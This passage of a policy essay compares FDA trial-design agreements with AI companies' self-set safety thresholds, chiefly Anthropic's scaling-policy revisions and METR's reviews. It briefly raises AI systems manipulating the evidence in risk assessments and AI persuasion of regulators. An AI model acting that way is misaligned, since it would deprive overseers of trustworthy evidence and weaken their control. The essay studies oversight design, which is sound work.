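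The journal's central promise is to publish whatever the study finds, so researchers gain little by explaining away a bad result. A safety reviewer can't promise to approve a chatbot however many dangerous requests it answers, so its developer would still have a reason to argue. The ban on reopening the methods is easier to copy. If the company in the chatbot example complains after three failures that one request was badly worded, the reviewer could refuse to consider the complaint because both sides had already agreed on the test's design.

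### How the FDA agrees to a trial design

Congress created the Special Protocol Assessment in 1997, in the same law that ordered the public list of drug trials. Before then, companies sometimes spent years and millions of dollars on an application, only for the FDA to change its advice about what approval required. That description comes from Amarin's *Complaint*, a 2015 lawsuit by a drug company that had lost its own agreement with the agency. The FDA's guidance for companies, FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), lays out the procedure:

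1. The company meets FDA staff to discuss the trial and how it fits into the development of the drug.
2. The company submits a complete protocol with a statistical analysis plan and specific questions. Each request covers one trial.
3. The FDA aims to reply within 45 days. If it needs outside advice, it aims to reply within 45 days of getting it. If the company sends revisions that nobody asked for, the agency normally treats the request as withdrawn and starts a new 45-day period.
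4. The FDA sends a letter that records what the two sides agree on and where they disagree. A company that does not get an agreement can revise the protocol, ask for another meeting, or run the trial anyway.

The agreement covers the features that determine whether the trial can support approval, such as patient eligibility, dose, endpoints and planned analyses. It does not cover every detail of the protocol.

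A trial that has started to screen or enroll patients does not qualify. The FDA wants to resolve major problems while the company can still change the design, and the law limits changes to an agreement once testing starts. The rule also keeps a company from lobbying for an endpoint on which its drug is already doing well.

An agreement does not guarantee approval, even if the company follows the protocol exactly. The FDA still reviews the whole application, including evidence from outside the trial. In terms of the chatbot example, the agreement fixes the admissible evidence and the test procedure but leaves the decision rule open. Companies may think it promises more. Amarin quotes a federal court that said in 2013 that such an agreement means the FDA will approve the drug if the company follows the protocol and the drug proves effective.

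### The escape clause

Once testing has begun, the law allows only two ways to change the agreement. The company can consent in writing, or the director of the reviewing division can find that a "substantial scientific issue" has emerged since then, one that matters for deciding whether the drug is safe or works. The FDA gives four examples of such an issue:

- New data call into question whether the agreed endpoint matters to patients.
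- A safety concern appears about the drug or others of its type.
- Doctors change how they diagnose or treat the disease.
- The company's request turns out to have contained false statements or left out relevant facts.

The FDA is also no longer bound if the company departs from the protocol in an important way, for instance by changing the endpoint.

Before rescinding an agreement, the division director writes to the company with the reasons and offers a meeting. The director may also consult outside experts. If the director goes ahead, the company is entitled to another meeting and can then appeal to more senior officials. FDA officials make all of these decisions.

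The FDA's drug center made more than 1,000 agreements between 1997 and 2016 and rescinded fewer than 1% of them. That low rate is limited evidence of a solid commitment, because most agreements never tested it. If a drug misses its endpoint, the FDA can reject it without breaking any promise. The program also covers animal cancer studies and shelf-life tests. A better measure would be how often the FDA kept an agreement when a drug met an endpoint the agency no longer trusted, but the guidance does not report this.

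"Substantial scientific issue" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, since its content depends on a judgment the director makes later. The requirement of written consent also protects mainly the company, which can refuse a harder endpoint but would gladly accept an easier one, so it does little to stop the FDA from lowering its demands. Congress wanted to protect companies from a regulator that kept asking for more. A reviewer who fears being talked into approval needs a rule that makes it hard to ask for less.

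### The ANCHOR trial

The best-documented rescission concerns Vascepa, Amarin's purified fish-oil drug, which lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. People with high triglycerides have more heart disease, but in 2009 nobody had shown that lowering them would prevent heart attacks in patients already taking statins, the standard cholesterol drugs.

In July 2009, the FDA and Amarin nevertheless agreed on a trial called ANCHOR, with the change in triglycerides as the primary endpoint. Its patients were taking statins and had triglyceride levels of 200 to 499 milligrams per deciliter. Because of the uncertainty about heart attacks, the FDA also required Amarin to start a much larger trial, REDUCE-IT, which would count heart attacks and similar events. Amarin had to enroll at least half of REDUCE-IT's patients before the agency would look at the ANCHOR application. Amarin says this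 condition cost over $100 million and caused a delay of more than 16 months.

ANCHOR met all its primary and secondary endpoints in 2011, and Amarin applied for approval in February 2013. On October 16, the FDA asked a panel of outside advisers whether the fall in triglycerides would reduce heart disease, which ANCHOR was not designed to test. The panel did not support the wider use, which would have made 20% of the US population eligible for the drug, according to NEJM's *FDA Advisory Panel* (2013). On October 29, the FDA rescinded the agreement. Amarin's shares fell 16% in after-hours trading, according to Citeline's *RESCINDED*.

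According to BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013), the FDA's reason was that it no longer considered a change in triglycerides enough to establish that a drug reduces cardiovascular risk in these patients. The agency relied on three trials in which adding other triglyceride-lowering drugs to a statin failed to reduce heart attacks and similar events. Amarin had an objection to each trial.

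| Trial | Drug added to a statin | When the outcome emerged | Amarin's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCORD-Lipid | Fenofibrate | March 2010 | The FDA reaffirmed the ANCHOR design two months later |
| AIM-HIGH | Niacin | May 2011 | Most patients did not have high triglycerides |
| HPS2-THRIVE | Niacin with laropiprant | 2012 | About 74% of patients had normal triglycerides |

Amarin asked the division to reconsider, but in January 2014 the division declined to reinstate the agreement and pointed to REDUCE-IT as the right test of the drug (RTTNews, *Amarin Reports FDA Response To ANCHOR SPA Agreement Reinstatement Request*, 2014). A group made up mostly of Amarin investors had already petitioned the FDA's commissioner to overturn the rescission (BioCentury, *Group petitions FDA to overturn rescission of ANCHOR SPA*, 2013). Amarin itself appealed through three levels of the agency and received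 a final denial in September 2014. In April 2015, the FDA refused to approve the wider use and told Amarin that REDUCE-IT's results could make up for the missing evidence. Amarin then sued for the right to tell doctors about ANCHOR's results, but did not ask the court to restore the agreement.

REDUCE-IT, a trial of 8,179 patients, succeeded. Bhatt and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that over about five years, 17.2% of patients on Vascepa had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 22.0% on a placebo. In December 2019, the FDA approved Vascepa to reduce cardiovascular risk in high-risk patients with raised triglycerides.

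### A broken promise or a working escape clause?

Amarin argued that the FDA had learned nothing important after signing the agreement. The link between lowering triglycerides and preventing heart attacks was unproven in 2009, which is why the agency insisted on REDUCE-IT. When the two sides amended the agreement in May 2010, the ACCORD-Lipid results were already public, and the FDA kept the endpoint. Amarin also argued that the FDA could withdraw only if an issue amounted to a public health concern. That phrase comes from performance goals the FDA had agreed to, not from the law.

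In its 2014 denial, the FDA cited the "accumulation and totality" of the evidence since the trial began, including "reevaluation and improved understanding" of what scientists knew, rather than any single discovery. The 2018 guidance uses almost the same words to describe when the agency may abandon an agreement. This is a broad reading of the clause. A regulator can nearly always say it has come to understand old evidence better, so a promise with that exception depends heavily on the regulator's restraint.

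Two large trials failed after the 2010 amendment, which weakened the endpoint's underlying assumption that lowering triglycerides helps patients. Without the escape clause, the FDA could not have refused the drug on the grounds that lower triglycerides might not help them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial had already shown that a plausible surrogate endpoint can be badly misleading.

The success of REDUCE-IT is little evidence for the endpoint, even though it seems to vindicate Amarin. The benefit did not depend on whether a patient's triglycerides reached the normal range. In 2022, another large trial, PROMINENT, found that pemafibrate lowered triglycerides by about a quarter without reducing cardiovascular events. Some researchers also suspect that the mineral oil in REDUCE-IT's placebo harmed the comparison group and exaggerated the benefit. The FDA was probably right to reject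 the criterion even though the drug turned out to work.

The agency handled the timing much worse. AIM-HIGH stopped in May 2011, but the FDA did not rescind the agreement until more than two years later, after Amarin had paid for much of the enrollment in REDUCE-IT and submitted its application. Under the 2018 guidance, staff should announce such decisions as early as possible. Companies that expect late reversals have less reason to pay for research, the problem that commitment solves in Henry and Ottaviani's model.

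The direction of a change to the criteria matters most for defending against persuasion. The FDA used its escape clause to demand more evidence, against the applicant's wishes. A clause that only lets reviewers become stricter can be unfair and expensive, but it gives a persuasive applicant nothing to exploit. Clauses that let reviewers accept less are the dangerous ones, so the rules for amending criteria have to treat tightening and loosening differently.

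### Approval on a different endpoint

In 2021, the FDA moved in the opposite direction with aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. Biogen had run two nearly identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, whose primary endpoint was a score for memory and daily functioning. It stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. After more data came in, the high dose showed a modest benefit in EMERGE and none in ENGAGE.

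Biogen had explanations for the failure. It had raised the dose for some patients partway through, and fewer people in ENGAGE had received the full dose for long enough. A few patients in that trial had also declined unusually fast. These explanations might have been true, but Biogen offered them after seeing the results. The FDA's statisticians objected to the application. In November 2020, the agency asked 11 outside advisers whether EMERGE could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain.

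The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 anyway, on another basis. Under a procedure called accelerated approval, it can accept an early sign that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit and require the company to confirm the benefit later. The FDA relied on evidence that aducanumab removed amyloid plaque, a protein deposit, from patients' brains. At the November meeting, an FDA official had told the advisers that the agency was not using plaque as a substitute for clinical benefit. Three of the advisers resigned over the approval.

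Aducanumab is probably the closest real case to the worry about persuasive safety cases. A 2022 report by two US House committees called the approval process "rife with irregularities". FDA staff had worked closely with Biogen for months to make sense of the failed trials, and together they wrote a briefing document for the advisers. This doesn't prove that Biogen talked the agency into a mistake. FDA officials believed that the plaque mattered, and they had some reason to. Lecanemab, a later drug that also clears plaque, slowed patients' decline by 27% over 18 months in a trial that met its planned endpoint. But Biogen abandoned aducanumab in 2024, before the required follow-up trial finished, so nobody learned whether aducanumab itself helps.

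A binding decision rule would have prevented the approval. If the FDA had committed to approving the drug only when both trials met the primary endpoint, neither Biogen's explanations nor the plaque data would have affected the decision. The Special Protocol Assessment contains no such rule, since it restricts only the FDA's freedom to reject what it had agreed to accept.

### uniQure and the FDA, 2024 to 2026

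A current dispute shows what can happen when an understanding about the evidence isn't formally binding. uniQure has developed AMT-130, a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder. Surgeons deliver the therapy directly into the brain. uniQure compared its patients with similar untreated people in a patient registry instead of a randomized comparison group. In late 2024, it announced that the FDA had agreed this comparison could support accelerated approval. In November 2025, it announced that the agency no longer considered the comparison adequate as the main evidence.

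In uniQure's view, the FDA had changed the criteria after seeing an analysis whose plan the company had shared with it beforehand. The argument for the FDA's harder line is that matching can account only for differences the registry records, and that patients who know they have had brain surgery may do better for a while on tests that depend partly on effort and mood. A senior FDA official called the treatment a "failed product", according to Nexithon Technologies' *uniQure's Huntington's Gene Therapy Reaches the FDA on a Missed Endpoint* (2026).

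At a June 2026 meeting with uniQure, the FDA changed its position again and accepted the three-year analysis as the main basis for an application, according to RTTNews' *UniQure Moves Toward Accelerated Approval Path For AMT-130 After FDA Signals Support*. Boggs, in *Flexibility restored?*, called this another "about-face". The change followed the departures of FDA commissioner Marty Makary and of Vinay Prasad, who had led the agency's center for vaccines and gene therapies. Bell (2026), in *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA*, reported that some analysts saw the new leadership as more flexible. If they are right, the standard of evidence for this treatment depended partly on who was in office.

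On September 29, *uniQure stock crashes as Huntington's gene therapy data weaken* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the treatment had failed to slow the disease significantly after four years. The company's shares fell 41%, although analysts pointed to mitigating circumstances and a secondary endpoint that still looked strong. On November 2, the FDA accepted the application for review based on the three-year data, and it aims to decide by May 1, 2027. According to Nexithon Technologies, the trial meant to confirm the benefit has not yet enrolled a patient.

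A binding agreement on the three-year analysis would have protected uniQure from the reversal in 2025. It would also have committed the FDA to a result that looked weaker a year later. The agency would then have had to decide whether the four-year data raised a substantial scientific issue or were just a disappointing follow-up.

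## What happened when AI companies set their thresholds in advance?

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards the company would have to add when a model reached them. It was the first such framework from an AI company, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic had revised it eight times by July 2026. No other AI company has as long a record of how it handled its thresholds when its models approached them.

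### An if-then promise

The first version consisted of conditional commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of capability, such as enough biological knowledge to help someone make a dangerous weapon, Anthropic would introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If the safeguards for the next level weren't ready in time, the company would pause development and release. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped to make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It had also hoped that competitors would copy the policy, and that reaching a threshold would help convince governments to act.

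Anthropic committed to detailed safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3 but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what such powerful models would require.

One of the ASL-3 thresholds was numerical. A model would reach it by completing at least half of a set of tasks that were steps toward copying itself and surviving without human help. Each task would take a human expert two to eight hours. An appendix named five tasks, but only as placeholders that Anthropic expected to change substantially. Anthropic had therefore set the pass mark before it finished writing the test, which is like announcing "no failures" in the chatbot example and letting the developer choose the questions.

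The promise to pause also had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still took the promise as binding, and the company did not correct them.

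### The dispute over the 2024 rewrite

Version 2.0, from October 2024, replaced the 50% pass mark with descriptions of what a model could do. The new threshold for AI research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or to speed up AI progress dramatically. The ability to self-replicate became a "checkpoint", which would trigger more testing but not automatically stricter safeguards.

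Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it had replaced the placeholder tasks with others without updating the policy. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

Critics objected that the "if" no longer depended on a test result. Under the new procedure, staff chose and ran the tests, then wrote a report arguing that the model was far enough below the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, decided whether the report was good enough. Some critics said that Anthropic had dropped its predefined evaluations. Defenders replied that it had never had any, since the first version of the policy did not fully specify any test or require staff to design the tests before training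 a model.

The defenders were right about the tests, but the critics had a good point about the number. Although a pass mark of 50% on unfinished tasks is a weak commitment, outsiders could at least have compared it with a published score. They had no similar way to check whether a model was "sufficiently" far from a threshold described in words.

The rewrite drew on methods for writing safety cases and put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to release the model. But it also had the company's executives review an argument written by their own staff.

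### A change shortly before a release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on May 14, 2025. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3 safeguards.

The revision relaxed the ASL-3 requirement for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of it. The standard had covered theft by employees, except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The new version also exempted insiders who had lasting access to the systems that process the weights, or who could request more access to them. A reasonable argument for this is that it is very hard to stop people from stealing what they need to handle at work. But Anthropic made the change when it already knew which model would have to meet the requirement and how far its own security had progressed. A rule that fixed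 the criteria before testing began would have prevented that, or at least postponed the change until the next model.

The same release is also the best evidence that the policy worked. Anthropic could not tell whether its model had passed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but it applied the stricter safeguards. To meet its own standard, it developed classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. The ambiguous result therefore counted against the applicant, as it should by default in a safety case. Anthropic considers this one of the policy's successes and describes the cost as reasonable.

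### Why Anthropic gave up on preset levels

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy again. It explained that preset capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its main example, its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and those results were ambiguous too. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

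This explains why the thresholds failed to convince outsiders, but not why they could no longer bind the company. When a result was ambiguous, Anthropic had added the safeguards. It said the harm was that private uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action by other companies and governments.

The difficulty of complying seems to have mattered more. A single company might not have been able to put the safeguards for higher levels in place. Anthropic cited RAND, a research institute, which had reported that meeting the strongest of RAND's five security standards was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. It also argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the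 pace of AI development.

Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would lead to expensive safeguards or a pause. Avoiding that declaration is like explaining away a failed test, except that the developer doesn't have to persuade an outside reviewer.

### What replaced them

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It no longer contains the implied promise to pause if risks become unacceptable. Three other mechanisms are meant to compensate:

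- **Public goals.** A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists planned improvements in security, testing and other areas. Anthropic grades its own progress and does not treat the goals as hard commitments.
- **Risk reports.** Every three to six months, the company publishes an assessment of its models' abilities, their safeguards and the remaining risk. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.
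- **Some outside review.** Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that readers would need to judge the conclusions.

According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is adequate and what to do next. A report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, only if its argument depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks. The officer also interprets the policy where it is unclear.

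For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model crosses a threshold make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. It says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. In Kaplow's terms, the company replaced rules with standards. It acknowledged that people may disagree about what a good risk assessment looks like.

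Anthropic warns in the policy that once AI systems can automate research, they may produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence. It therefore asks for "very high evidentiary standards" at that point, but does not define them. So a reviewer would have to decide whether the evidence is good enough while reading an argument that the AI may have helped write.

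### How outsiders judged the change

Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep its promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer more transparency. They preferred the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

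They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have caused a scandal, whereas a risk report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk and defends the release will attract less attention. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they lost less than it might seem, because they had never thought a pause was likely.

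Two of Williams and Freund's criticisms concern the reviewer. They say Anthropic is "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic had also dropped a rule that required an "affirmative case" for safety once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. On the first point, Anthropic had already argued that no well-established organizations existed to carry out broader reviews. Williams and Freund answered that promising to work with such organizations would help create them.

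### A threshold put to the test

The threshold for automated AI research was the first real test of the new arrangement. Anthropic changed its wording several times in 2026. In February, a model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By April, the threshold would be crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also be crossed if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and automation was a plausible cause.

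Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, makes it harder to conclude that the threshold has been crossed in the second way. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace Anthropic had observed before AI contributed much, and the trend must seem "likely", rather than merely possible, to lead to even greater acceleration.

The policy defines a doubling of the rate of progress as two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year, their combined gain is ninefold, so a doubling requires a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because research also depends on computing power.

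The table uses the eight parts of a complete commitment to show what Anthropic had settled. The entries on amendment come from version 3.1.

| Part | What Anthropic fixed | What it left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation | How fast progress would have been without AI's help |
| Admissible evidence | – | Whether test scores, surveys or forecasts count |
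| Test procedure | – | How to measure overall capabilities |
| Threshold | A factor of 2 | How certain the company has to be |
| Decision rule | Certain security, monitoring and review plans apply | Whether to slow down |
| Default | A merely plausible link to automation is enough | What to conclude if the speed itself is in doubt |
| Power to amend | Two executives propose changes and the board approves them | – |
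| Lock | – | When to make changes, which can take effect on publication |

### 1.97 or 2?

Anthropic said in a risk report published in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded 2.

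METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, read the private version and calculated that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the example with the ninefold gain, that would be 76-fold growth in a year (9¹·⁹⁷) instead of 81-fold, and no measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

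METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low from the models the company had on July 15, one week after the stricter wording took effect. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Alongside that review, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal performance data, computing power, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and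 that it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. In the ninefold example, a range of 1.1 to 2.9 would mean between 11-fold and 585-fold growth in a year. The estimate also depends on the baseline period, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives as March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already helping researchers during part of that period, progress without its help would have been slower and the true acceleration larger.

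Other kinds of evidence required other assumptions. For its February risk report, Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR (2026) thought that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. By the fall, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how one might convert such a figure into a rate of progress:

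1. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress.
2. Finding better algorithms requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
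3. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the new pace takes still more, perhaps ten times.

By this calculation, a 12-fold speed-up would cross the threshold. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and each step depends on an assumption that Anthropic's policy does not settle. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from the published report and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

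### Anthropic's decision in November

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it published a description of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

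As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. One is about a single model, and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The words "or expect" made the second statement possible. They also meant that no test result could have forced the decision or ruled it out.

The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* had predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, a leading AI company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic did make the threshold stricter in July, but in November it declared the threshold met. This somewhat supports the company's argument that the old policy discouraged honest declarations, because the consequences of declaring a threshold met are much easier to accept under the new policy. They include more ambitious security research, complete logs of AI development, systematic tests of its models'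 behavior and risk reports with outside review.

None of these plans requires Anthropic to stop. In version 3.1, it promised to delay a model that crosses the threshold in only two situations, and it decides whether either applies. If it has a clear lead over its competitors, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost the lead. It would also delay the model if there were strong evidence that all competitors with such models could make that argument themselves.

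Outside review has given the public information it would not otherwise have had, but its power is limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October about another part of the August report, disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing. For the November assessment, METR was allowed to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and it reported that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR can publish its disagreement with a risk report but cannot reject the report.

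### Who holds the pen elsewhere

Other frameworks also leave most of these decisions to the developer. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with new laws, but it still bases its management of the most serious risks on its own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it will update the governance framework as its processes and legal requirements change.

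Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also write their own risk tiers and make the first judgment, but the European Commission's AI Office supervises them, whereas Anthropic's policy includes no outside authority.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million if a company breaks its own framework. But a company may rewrite the framework, including its thresholds, without penalty if it publishes any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

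| Framework | Who writes the criteria? | Who judges whether a model meets them? | Who can change them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Its board, on a proposal from those two executives |
| OpenAI's frameworks | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| EU Code of Practice | The company, following the Code's requirements | The company first, under the AI Office's supervision | The company, under the AI Office's supervision |
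| SB 53 | The company | The company, though the state can penalize it for breaking its framework | The company, with published reasons |

### Did pre-commitment fail, or did nobody try it?

One reading of this history is that fixing criteria in advance does not work for frontier AI. Anthropic knew its models better than anyone else and had said publicly that it wanted its thresholds to bind it. Within two and a half years, it could not tell whether its models had crossed some of those thresholds. An outside reviewer would have the same difficulty. After 11 weeks with access to private data, METR still could not determine whether the pace of progress had risen by a tenth or almost tripled.

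The other reading is that Anthropic never made a commitment in the relevant sense, because it bound only itself. The FDA's trial agreements bind the agency as well as the drug company. Anthropic wrote its own criteria, judged its models against them and amended them when it chose to. Nobody outside the company had the power to object, and the highest levels contained nothing to enforce.

Anthropic's behavior fits the second reading better. The results were ambiguous both in May 2025, when the company added the stricter safeguards, and in February 2026, when it abandoned the system that had required them. By the second decision, the company had more to lose by continuing. Two decisions are not much evidence, but they suggest that a developer keeps a threshold it set for itself only until it has too much to lose by doing so. An outside reviewer could remove that pressure only with authority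 over all the competing companies, because if it oversaw just one, that company's rivals could still move ahead. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are adequate.

A reviewer could have settled much of the dispute over the August report by choosing an index, a baseline and a rule for uncertainty beforehand, though the measurement problem would remain. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 would put Anthropic over the threshold if a doubling counted whenever the evidence could not exclude it, but not if the company had to be confident of a doubling. The first rule is the right one for an early warning, and a reviewer could have chosen it without seeing the data.

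## Does the contest only move to the writing of the criteria?

Anthropic wrote its own thresholds, so it never had to talk anyone else into them. A regulator that wanted to write them would have to ask companies like Anthropic what to measure and how. A company with a persuasive AI could start arguing at that point, long before it submitted a safety case. This is the displacement argument against fixing acceptance criteria in advance:

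1. Someone has to write the criteria.
2. The writers depend on advice from people who know the technology.
3. An applicant, or its AI, can shape that advice.
4. Persuasion works at least as well on the writers as it would have worked on the reviewers.
5. Fixing the criteria in advance therefore gains nothing.

Someone has to write the criteria, and even those a regulator copies from another industry were written by somebody. The claims about advice and persuasion can be tested against evidence, but nearly all the evidence so far concerns human lobbyists.

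### Who advises the writers?

American air pollution law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to find the cleanest plants in each industry and set numerical limits for the rest based on their performance. The agency therefore has to know what equipment each industry uses and how well it works. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wagner, Barnes and Peters counted who had contacted the agency about 90 of these rules.

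According to *Rulemaking in the Shade*, industry contacted the EPA informally an average of 84 times per rule before the agency published a proposal, while public interest groups did so 0.7 times. The agency's own requests for information led to another 86 written exchanges with industry. One EPA official explained that without such help the agency would write ridiculous rules, because "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". Industry also submitted about 81% of the comments on the published proposals, and public interest groups 4%. The changes the EPA then made favored industry by four to one.

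The four-to-one figure is rough. The researchers assumed that every change that weakened a rule came from industry, and they counted small changes the same as large ones. Some of the changes probably corrected mistakes. The EPA may also have proposed stricter rules than it wanted because it expected to compromise. But these were numerical limits, which leave a reviewer little to decide, and industry was heavily involved in writing them.

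For AI, the European Union has given much of this work to JTC 21, a joint committee of two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC. The committee writes the technical standards that have to fill in what the AI Act leaves open, such as what counts as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If a company follows a standard that the European Commission has accepted, the law presumes that it complies.

The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials follow the committee's work and advise it but do not draft the standards. The Commission can refuse a finished standard, but it has no power over the technical content while the committee is writing. It also told campaigners that it held no documents showing whom the committee's experts work for.

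The campaigners had good reason to ask. Interviewees in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) described experts who seemed unconnected and backed the same point, but turned out to work for the same big technology companies. The group also counted the experts on national AI committees and found that corporate interests held 56% of the places in France, 50% in Britain and 58% in the Netherlands (Euronews, 2025). However, the group campaigns against corporate influence, and its count does not show what the experts contributed to the standards. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on November 25 without finding maladministration.

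Changing who writes the criteria would not remove the dependence on advice. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes a proposal by Yeung and Shaw that the European Commission take charge of standards that cause serious political disagreement. The Commission would be responsible for the text, but it would still need someone to explain how the systems work.

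### Can an applicant shape the advice?

The simplest way to shape advice is to leave out information. Around 2002, a court ordered OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, to set a stricter limit for hexavalent chromium, an industrial chemical that causes lung cancer. In *Selected science*, Michaels and colleagues (2006) accuse the chromium industry of keeping critical data from the agency during the hearings. According to *Shiny Science*, a news report on their paper, manufacturers had commissioned a study that found a significantly higher risk of lung cancer just above 1 microgram per cubic meter of air, when the limit in force was 52. One of the paper's authors belonged to a group that had sued for a stricter limit, so this is one side's account.

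If the accusation is right, the manufacturers used the same tactic as the aircraft makers in Jiang's example, who kept quiet about failed test flights. The remedy is also the same. A company that wants to advise on AI criteria could be required to hand over all its relevant test results first.

Applicants can also supply more advice than anyone has time to check. In a survey, former EPA regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, and a language model can produce thousands of these. In the political persuasion experiments, AI was most persuasive when it filled the conversation with facts. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, list setting policy and standards among the decisions that AI persuasion could influence.

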